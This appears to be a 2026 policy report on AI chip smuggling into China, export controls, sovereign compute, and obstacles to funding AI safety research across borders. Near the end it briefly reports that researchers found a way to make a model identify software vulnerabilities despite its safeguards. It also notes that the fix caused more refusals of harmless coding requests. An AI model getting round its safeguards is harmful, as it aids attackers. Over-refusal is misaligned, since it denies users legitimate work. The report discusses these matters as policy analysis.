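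Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI made two estimates because a smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China.

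The supply-side estimate adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up almost 90 percent of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion in Nvidia servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

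Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. Next it scaled up the result to include undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. That assumption, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, has a large effect on the estimate. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversion were real, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI's supply-side simulations have a median of 530,000.

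For the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, assuming 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added roughly a fifth because some buyers arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the simulations from both sides to get its final estimate. The two medians are close, but this is limited confirmation because both ranges are wide and some cases contribute to both sides. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000 H100e, based on a similar number of chips but slower chip models.

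Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade would equal about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The two figures can't be added together, because they may include some of the same servers.

Black-market prices give an idea of how much the controls add to the price of chips. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a dealer sold chips worth $180 million at normal prices for $230 million. In another, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. These surcharges of 28 and 106 percent are equivalent to taxes of about 22 and 51 percent on what buyers earn from compute. In the two-country example at the start, taxes of that size reduce total output by less than 1 percent and about 5 percent, respectively. Buyers who can't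 find a smuggler, or don't dare to use one, face a higher barrier.

Legal chips are also expensive for their speed. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s, with a combined speed equal to about 220,000 H100s. That is around $82,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about $18,000 in the Supermicro case. The comparison overstates the price gap, because the H20 has a lot of fast memory and runs trained models better than its rated speed suggests.

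There is little evidence yet of how the new limit has affected rentals. Before it came out, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad, according to The Tech Portal. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that the seller GPU Mart later attributed a surge in B300 sales to the limit. One dealer's account of its own market is weak evidence. But if customers who lose rented chips buy smuggled ones instead, the rule will reduce China's compute by less than the rented compute it cuts off.

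### Huawei and China's own restrictions

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that by the end of 2025 China had obtained computing power equal to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100s through legal imports and domestic production. Subtracting Nvidia's H20 chips leaves about 1 million, which still includes older legal imports and chips from other Chinese makers. Nvidia had supplied the equivalent of over 12 million H100s, more than 60 percent of the world's compute. Huawei's total output was therefore at most about 8 percent of Nvidia's, and probably well below that.

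The gap between individual chips is also large. It takes more than four of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match the rated speed of one Nvidia B300.

Earlier American limits held back Chinese manufacturing less than officials expected. The 2022 rules were meant to stop China from making chips with features of 16 nanometres or smaller. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC.

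Chinese designers can also order chips from factories abroad, but the November rule makes this harder. Foreign factories must presume that many advanced chips are for data centres, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is from China or another listed country. The factory generally needs a licence unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that lack approval, although Israel isn't the target.

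The Chinese government also limits Chinese companies' access to American chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume. An American licence therefore doesn't guarantee that a chip will reach a Chinese buyer. The restriction also leaves more of the Chinese market to Huawei.

China can also make foreign chip production more expensive, because it dominates the supply of several materials. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which some chips need, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It began to require licences for several rare earth elements in April 2025. China expanded these controls that October, then suspended the expansion for a year under a trade deal with the United States. In return, BIS suspended, for a year from 10 November 2025, a rule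 that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to International Trade Insights (2025).

### The case for and against

The main argument for broad controls is that a ban on sales to China's army alone would achieve little, because nobody can reliably separate civilian from military buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the armed forces the best commercial AI and could make any civilian laboratory a military supplier.

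A military that needs a few thousand chips can probably get them from the hundreds of thousands smuggled into China. The controls therefore can't do much about small military systems, such as a model that identifies targets in drone footage. They can limit how many large models Chinese developers train and how many people or AI agents use them, because both take far more chips. The security argument for the controls is strongest if the danger comes from AI at that scale.

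The evidence suggests that the controls reduce China's compute. Even with smuggled chips included, Chinese companies owned less than a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and buyers wouldn't pay black-market surcharges if chips were easy to get. The reduction is hard to measure because American companies were also buying chips at an extraordinary rate and Beijing was turning H20s away. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. If the wedge is near the top of the black-market range, the two-country example suggests that the harm from China's use of its chips would have to offset almost a third of the value of what it makes with them.

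Critics reply that controls give Huawei a protected market and push China towards an independent supply of chips. Nvidia made a related argument against the remote-access rule, saying that limits on rentals would backfire on the United States. Renting does have an advantage for Washington, since the operator can cut off a customer but can't retrieve a smuggled server. However, a developer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

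China's refusal of the H20 weakens the claim that American sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Beijing favoured domestic chips even when Washington was willing to sell. Huawei's limited output suggests that controls deprive China of a great deal of compute in the short run. The long-run effect is less certain, because SMIC has made a 7-nanometre chip and the manufacturing gap may not last.

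The controls also burden countries they don't target. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor now has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor nearby only needs its supplier to file reports. A six-month wait would cost about 3.5 percent of a site's value in the Carnegie Endowment's model, giving local companies a clear reason to let American ones build instead. Dechert warns lenders that a licence problem can delay a project, cut its revenue and reduce the value of the chips that secure the loan.

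BIS can argue that the trade gap and the Megaspeed case give it good reason to be wary of Malaysia. It also considers the quality of a country's own export controls when it reviews applications, so stronger Malaysian controls could ease the burden. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the disclosures are accurate, BIS could approve honest operators more quickly.

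Enforcement is harder for rentals than for shipments. Export Law Blog questions how BIS would know that a Chinese company was using a server in a distant country. The new rule makes suppliers do much of the checking, which should work with large companies that fear losing access to Nvidia. It will work less well with front companies, which are set up to give convincing false answers.

The broad limit also affects research that might reduce the danger, because BIS made an exception for recommender systems but not for AI safety research. A university group in Beijing could still rent 100 H100s abroad from an operator with few enough other covered customers, but an operator near the threshold has to apply for a licence or turn the group away.

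## Buying computing power across borders: trust, data law and national control

Even where American export law allows a company to rent chips abroad, the company still has to trust the seller. Several countries hope to attract customers with cheap power or tax breaks. Meirkhanova (2026) describes Kazakhstan's "Data Center Valley" and a zone for very large data centres in Uzbekistan. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to bring in foreign operators. But low prices may not be enough if buyers worry about who can read their data or switch off their service.

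### Why cheap power isn't enough

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. The model is Ricardian, meaning that countries trade because some can produce a thing more cheaply than others. It starts from each country's cost of producing compute and caps how much each can supply. Buyers then compare delivered prices. Training can take place anywhere at no extra cost, but inference costs more the longer a signal takes to reach the user. The delivered price also includes a sovereignty premium that depends on both the buyer's and the seller's country, so the same Kazakh data centre could face a low premium from one country's buyers and a high one from another's.

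Lokshin (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, lists the data behind the model, including construction costs, electricity prices, temperatures, internet delays between countries, and World Bank scores for the rule of law and the quality of regulation. Some inputs are rougher, such as the index of grid reliability, which combines a governance score with Lokshin's own judgement of each grid. A country with weak institutions may therefore lose points in more than one part of the model.

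The cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, because chips make up most of the cost and sell for about the same price everywhere. Free electricity would save the American site in the Carnegie Endowment's model less than 5 percent of its revenue. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers in Lokshin's model, but a lack of trust between them and buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all their exports.

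Suppose a buyer can get compute for 100 at home or for 85 from a foreign site, a 15 percent discount. If the buyer adds a sovereignty premium of 20 percent, the foreign compute effectively costs 85 × 1.20 = 102, and the foreign seller loses the sale. The two options effectively cost the same when the premium is 100/85 − 1, or about 18 percent.

| Foreign price (home price = 100) | Price with a 20 percent premium | Break-even premium |
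| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 | 105.6 | 14% |
| 85 | 102 | 18% |
| 80 | 96 | 25% |

The premium is the discount a buyer wants for accepting the risk, so nobody receives it. The seller in the middle row would have to charge 83.3 to match the home price, and would lose money on every sale if 85 only covers its costs.

For inference, delay lowers the break-even premium further, from 18 to 14 percent at a price of 85 if the slower service costs the buyer 3. GZERO Media (2026) reports that data centres for inference have to be much closer to users than those for training. That is probably too strong for chatbots, because a model takes far longer to write an answer than a signal takes to cross an ocean, but it is more plausible for services that must react at once, such as live speech.

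*The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), which uses a separate World Bank model, also finds that countries need skilled staff, little regulatory friction and low risk to do well in cloud services. Selling only to other developing countries wouldn't replace the lost customers. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), high-income countries bought 84 percent of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries bought almost none.

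Paying a premium to avoid the risk of a cut-off can be reasonable. If a cut-off would cost a buyer four times its annual compute bill, and the buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of one each year, the expected annual loss is 20 percent of the bill. The premium is a wasteful barrier only to the extent that it exceeds the real risk. Whether it does is hard to check because cut-offs are rare.

### Who may hold the data, and who may read it

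Data localisation laws require certain data to stay in the country, so buyers can't send that data to foreign providers even when computing is cheaper abroad. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data they collect in China inside the country. Computer Weekly reports that South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program has historically set local requirements that effectively kept foreign providers out of public-sector work. Korea's data protection authority also investigated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad without the required safeguards.

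Data localisation laws are most burdensome in countries with no AI chips to rent, where a strict law forces an organisation to buy its own chips or go without. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, researchers found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in only 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training.

Storing data at home doesn't always stop foreign governments from obtaining it. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to give US law enforcement data they control under a valid order, wherever the data is stored. Microsoft's representatives admitted in a French hearing that the company can't rule out having to disclose data stored in Europe, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). A legal opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for the German interior ministry reached the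 same conclusion about data centres in the EU. China has similar laws for its own companies.

Encryption can help if the customer keeps the keys, as S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* points out. It protects stored files better than AI workloads, because a chip normally has to decrypt data before working on it.

In response, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. It would require public bodies to assess the risk of each cloud service they buy and choose one of four levels of protection. *Cloud*, an article in the German Digital Magazin, gives the Commission's estimates for the first three levels, and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives the figure for the fourth.

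| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of public-sector data or services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Data stays in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | No government outside the EU can switch the service off | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with rules on staff citizenship | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | 1% |

American companies can already meet the first level through their European data centres. The CLOUD Act prevents them from meeting the top two levels, unless the Commission makes an exception at level 3. The proposal would therefore exclude them from only about a tenth of public-sector demand, and private customers could still use any provider. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* notes that public bodies could also keep an American provider if switching would bring "disproportionate costs". Only 15 of the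 120 points in a tender are meant to favour European suppliers.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November, and the target for final adoption is late 2027. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says the negotiators fear "sovereignty washing", in which providers get a sovereign label without offering the protection it implies. They want accredited auditors to do the assessments.

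### Cut-offs, changing rules and credit

According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide, including companies that used them through cloud platforms. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

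The order applied to models, so it would not have affected a customer renting chips to run a different model. But the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is also the basis for the chip controls, and at first gave allies no exemption. Sanctions can also cut off access to services. Tech Times reports that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him.

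Frequent rule changes add to the premium even if no single rule is very harmful. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the Trump administration withdrew it, and the November 2026 rule applied to Malaysia and four other countries three days after its release. The Carnegie model assumes that a data centre earns money for twelve years, so an investor has to guess what several future governments will do. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, finds that investment goes to places with predictable rules, particularly on data.

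IFC also lists access to finance, which may matter more than electricity. If a company repays a loan for chips in four equal annual payments, each payment is 14 percent higher at 12 percent interest than at 6 percent. If chips make up 70 percent of the site's cost, the higher interest raises the total by about 10 percent. The site in the example would then have to charge 93 instead of 85, and the break-even premium would fall from 18 to 7 percent. Export controls also make these loans riskier, because a lender may need an American licence to resell chips seized from a bankrupt operator.

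Governments can reduce the premium through negotiation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a framework for "digital embassies", in which a country keeps legal protection for data or systems it places in another country. Under such an agreement, a Kazakh data centre could offer a German ministry protection from Kazakh courts, but not from American law if the operator were American or the site depended on new American chips.

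### Who runs the data centres

A data centre in the customer's own country can still have a foreign operator. To see how common this is, Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2026). They asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries, then checked the results by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. The projects are in 123 countries and represent $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, which few projects publish.

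| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, except in China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the investment, because their projects are much larger. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share of investment at 53 percent, but this counts Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the foreign share is about 49 percent, nearly all of it American. The American share would be 48 percent if none of the operators the researchers couldn't identify were American, and 84 percent if all of them were.

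The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction in the Gulf and South-East Asia. It also mixes planned projects with finished ones and probably misses many in China.

Under international law, a country can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority on one of these grounds over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. This includes the 54 percent on American soil and the 48 percent of the rest that American companies run. The 54 percent figure covers data centres of every kind. For AI chips, Epoch AI puts 72 percent in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56 percent of that 18 percent, the same calculation gives 82 percent. American cloud companies own about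 80 percent of chips, which is close to that total.

A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, because the host country can forbid what an American court orders, forcing the company to break one country's law or the other's. But the risk of such an order is enough to worry a customer, and a data centre in the customer's capital does little to remove it. Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud", for instance, keeps government data inside the emirate on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the CLOUD Act can still apply because Oracle, an American company, operates it.

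### What national programmes buy

Governments are spending heavily to reduce this dependence. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists 184 government-backed projects as of June 2026. Data centres, supercomputers and other infrastructure make up 59 percent, AI models 32 percent and national datasets 9 percent. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 67 participating countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay for the first time.

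The money is much less widely spread. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix vague announcements with money already spent, and some budgets cover far more than chips. For example, CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi cloud at $3.54 billion, while 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would cost only around $320 million at the Colossus 2 campus's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

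More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April, though these projects may still run on Nvidia chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

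Countries can make their own AI models more easily than their own chips. A consortium led by SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days. At the price Anthropic paid for rented chips in 2024, this compute would cost $3.5 million to $5.2 million, or about 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on final training runs that year. Models of this kind are far behind the best ones but can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's models.

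Owning only one of compute, data and models may not give a country much control. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a planning model aimed at countries such as India, treats control over models as dependent on both data and compute, so money spent on one is largely wasted without the other. Only a few places, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes for compute, models and data. Forty percent of the countries in the CNAS index have a single project.

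National programmes also lose the advantages of size. The EU wants to help fund four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) says the call for proposals opened on 30 July and aims to raise €20 billion. If consortia build all the gigafactories, the sites will together have about as many chips as Colossus 2 had in June.

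Idle chips can raise the cost of computing far more than any of the differences in Lokshin's production costs. The commercial data centre in the Carnegie model rents out its chips 70 percent of the time. A cluster reserved for one government has fewer customers to use its chips when demand is low. If it is busy only 35 percent of the time, each useful hour costs twice as much. The World Bank says that local data centres need large local demand, as well as good and affordable energy.

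Building at home can also mean building where the environmental damage is high. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that one cluster of 1,024 chips in the Emirates uses 34.3 million litres of water a year, in one of the world's most water-stressed countries. A cluster on India's coal-heavy grid causes 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, compared with 1,964 tonnes in Kenya. Buyers could avoid much of that pollution if they trusted Kenyan data centres.

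### Insurance or duplication

The best argument for sovereign compute is that it insures a country against being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare sovereign compute to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the two are allies.

The insurance can be fairly cheap if a country wants to run models but not train leading ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services costs between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. This infrastructure would run open-weight models, which anyone can download. At Colossus 2's cost, $100 million would buy about 3,100 H100e, which is too little to train a leading model but could keep essential services working.

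Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, are more sceptical, because the companies selling "sovereign" AI decide what the word means. They compare these deals with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the 20th century. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one. Still, a government that buys a complete system from Nvidia or Microsoft may gain a new building without becoming any less dependent on foreign companies.

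CNAS similarly argues that leaving American cloud companies for national data centres only moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. That is true, but a foreign government can use some layers as pressure faster than others. A cloud customer can lose access in days, while a country that owns its chips can keep using them after an embargo and loses capacity gradually as they wear out or become obsolete. If chips last about four years, as in the Carnegie model, the country has some years to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

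The insurance argument is much weaker as a reason to do everything at home. A hundred countries with separate, half-used clusters would need far more chips than if they shared capacity. Waiting for a national data centre can also delay a ministry's use of AI by years, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the leaders, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

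Governments can limit the cost of domestic computing power by reserving it for essential services. If it costs twice as much as rented computing power, keeping everything at home doubles the bill, while keeping a tenth at home adds 10 percent. The reserve would work only if officials had already tested moving the essential services onto it. They would also need copies of the models in advance, because the US government has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, which are among the strongest available.

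## What stops safety research money, people and model access from crossing borders

About nine-tenths of the money in the large awards listed earlier went to American organisations, even though research grants need no export licence. A grant to a researcher in Bangalore or Nairobi must satisfy the funder's eligibility rules, American tax law, the recipient country's controls on foreign money and a bank's checks. The researcher may still need a visa, a supervisor and access to a model worth studying.

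### Who may apply

AI Forge, an American government research programme, is open only to American universities. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, asked only those universities for ideas in June, and Manifund lists the same restriction for the autumn round. Projects can receive $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The NSF, the American science agency that runs the programme with DARPA, presents it as a way to speed up AI breakthroughs for national security. That explains the restriction, but a method for making models more predictable would be just as useful if it were invented abroad.

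Mercor's fund accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain and pays their institutions, so Canadian and Indian groups are excluded. Foresight, a smaller funder, typically gives $30,000 to $100,000 and strongly prefers people who will work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub.

These rules may waste less than they seem to. If AI Forge pays for an American project that a foundation would otherwise have supported, the foundation can spend that money abroad, provided it has no such restrictions and looks for projects there. The German GTR fund has no geographic focus, but it expects to give only about $10 million this year.

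### American tax law

Most philanthropic safety money comes from the United States, where private foundations must follow extra rules when they make foreign grants. The IRS, the American tax authority, describes three ways to comply.

| Route | What the foundation does | Burden on the foreign grantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRS recognition | Keeps proof that the IRS recognises the grantee as a public charity | Applies to the IRS itself |
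| Equivalency determination | Gets written advice from a lawyer, accountant or licensed tax agent that the grantee is equivalent to an American public charity | Supplies legal documents, accounts and proof of broad support |
| Expenditure responsibility | Checks the grantee in advance, signs an agreement, collects reports and informs the IRS | Reports every year and accepts limits on how it uses the money |

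A foundation that follows none of these routes owes a tax of 20 percent of the grant, and managers who knowingly approved it can owe tax too. Small mistakes can also make a grant taxable. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes a foundation that left a grant off its annual return and added it in a late correction, but the IRS still treated the grant as taxable.

The equivalency route is hard for an organisation with one dominant funder. CAF America, which helps American donors give abroad, requires that a third of a grantee's contributions over five years come from at least 17 donors, with each counting for at most 2 percent of the total. Suppose a safety institute gets 70 percent of its income from Coefficient Giving and the rest from small donors. The large grant counts as only 2 percent, so the institute reaches 32 percent and falls short of a third. American law has a looser test for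 some organisations in this position, but meeting it takes more argument. CAF America also asks for five years of audited accounts, which favours older institutions.

Grants to foreign government bodies avoid most of this because the law treats them like grants to public charities. A state university or government institute is therefore easier to fund than an independent laboratory, regardless of which does better research.

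There are few published figures on cost. Wonder, a research service, estimates that an equivalency determination with outside lawyers takes three to four weeks and costs $5,000 to $10,000. That is at most 0.1 percent of a $10 million grant, but 17 to 33 percent of a $30,000 grant, which is about the average in a recent $1 million round run by the website grantmaking.ai. The provider NGOsource keeps completed determinations in a shared repository, so later funders don't have to repeat the work while a determination is current.

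Many foundations choose expenditure responsibility instead. It requires less information up front, according to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*, but the foundation may have to monitor the grant for several years. The grantee also has to promise not to spend the money on influencing legislation, which restricts policy groups that want to change their country's AI law but hardly affects researchers who study the inside of neural networks.

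Grants to individuals come under separate rules. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work.

### The recipient country's law

India has some of the most detailed controls on foreign grants, under its Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. A research institute needs either a five-year registration or permission for a single project, according to Outlook Business' *Is India Tightening The Rules Around Foreign Capital?*. All the money must first go into an account at one State Bank of India branch in New Delhi. Commercial investors use other channels designed for speed, so a foreign company can fund an Indian data centre more easily than a foreign charity can fund research on the AI systems running in it.

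New rules in June 2026 also require an organisation to choose its purposes from a fixed list, name the Indian states where it will work, and pay extra for each additional purpose or state, according to Mondaq's *FCRA Amendment Rules, 2026*. The list has five categories: religious, cultural, economic, educational and social. An AI safety group would probably have to describe its work as educational. Existing registrants have until 21 June 2027 to choose their purposes and states.

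Other conditions affect safety funders in particular:

- Organisations with foreigners in charge, other than people of Indian origin, will ordinarily not get registration or permission, as The New Indian Express' *New FCRA Rules and the debate over foreign funding* reports. This would rule out a typical international start-up with an American or British director.
- A group receiving instalments under project permission has to show that it has spent 75 percent of the earlier money before it gets more, with an accountant's certificate and an official check on site, according to Financial Express' *FCRA 2.0*.
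- If money comes through a donor-advised fund, which invests and distributes gifts on a donor's behalf, the recipient has to name the original donor. Some donors to AI safety prefer to be anonymous.
- To renew its registration, a group has to have spent at least 1 million rupees of foreign money, about $11,000, in two years.

A pending bill would go further and let an official authority take over assets bought with foreign money when a registration lapses. India's Parliament is expected to take it up this month, according to Republic World's *Parliament's Winter Session From December 21 To 30*. A funder thinking of buying a chip cluster for an Indian institute would have to allow for the risk of losing it.

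The Indian government says it wants to know where foreign money comes from and what it pays for. That concern is reasonable in AI policy, where some foreign grants pay people to influence governments. But the government's paperwork requirements also apply to laboratories that test models and do no lobbying.

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, puts foreign foundations under police supervision. To operate there, a foundation must either register an office with an approved Chinese sponsor or work through a Chinese partner that reports each temporary activity to the police at least 15 days in advance. Temporary activities can last at most a year, but large safety grants often run for two or three. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under other rules, so a foreign laboratory can usually work with a Chinese one more easily than a foreign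 foundation can fund it.

Foreign-agent laws are a different kind of barrier. Russia's law requires people and groups that receive foreign support to register and label what they publish, which can destroy their reputation at home even if the money arrives.

### Bank and sanctions checks

American sanctions law forbids payments to listed people and organisations. Foundations therefore check grantees and their directors against the Treasury's list, and the banks at both ends usually do the same. If a name resembles one on the list, the transfer can stop until someone supplies documents. These checks are mostly routine for a university in Singapore, but to fund one in Iran, a foundation needs a Treasury licence or a standing exemption that covers the work. Banks can also drop small charities when checking their payments costs more than the bank earns from them, and nobody seems to have measured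 how often this happens to AI safety groups.

### Visas and research security

Paying for a researcher to move can be simpler than sending money to their country, but the move depends on immigration law. American employers hire many foreign specialists on the H-1B visa. Most companies can get these visas only through an annual lottery, but universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the lottery. In September 2025, however, the Trump administration put a $100,000 charge on new applications for workers outside the country, at first for one year. While it applies, the charge adds as much to the cost of hiring one such researcher as three average grantmaking.ai grants.

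Research-security rules are meant to stop governments from acquiring sensitive work through academic contacts. American law bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects, and applicants must disclose their foreign positions and funding. The science agreement between the United States and China, renewed in December 2024, covers only basic research. Safety work is hard to classify under such rules. A test of whether a model can break into a network helps defenders, but attackers can also use the results to choose a model.

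Some joint work continues despite these barriers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including some from China and the West, and have met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. By comparison, Coefficient Giving gave $68 million to Epoch AI alone, though the dialogues may have other funders. Such meetings avoid most of the obstacles above because a foundation can pay for travel and a venue without funding a Chinese laboratory.

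### Losing access to the models

On 12 June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, which led Anthropic to switch them off three days after their release. The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. The ban could therefore stop a foreign safety researcher from studying a model that their own employer had built.

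According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests, which affect users in every country.

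For users abroad, the outage lasted about 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. American organisations began to get Mythos back on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for foreign partners. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

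The damage to research was probably modest that time, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. The restrictions on Britain's AI Security Institute in September were more serious, because pre-release testing is useful only if the results arrive before release. The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the United States had access, according to a letter from the institute's director. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

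Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Trump administration wanted to ensure that models were secure before partners received them. That is a fair reason for a short delay, because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a second team of testers may find a flaw that the first team missed, so security is a poor reason to exclude them altogether.

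The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is confident about access to the latest models but warns against assuming that any such arrangement is permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, and it lost part of that access despite having more money than any other government body of its kind.

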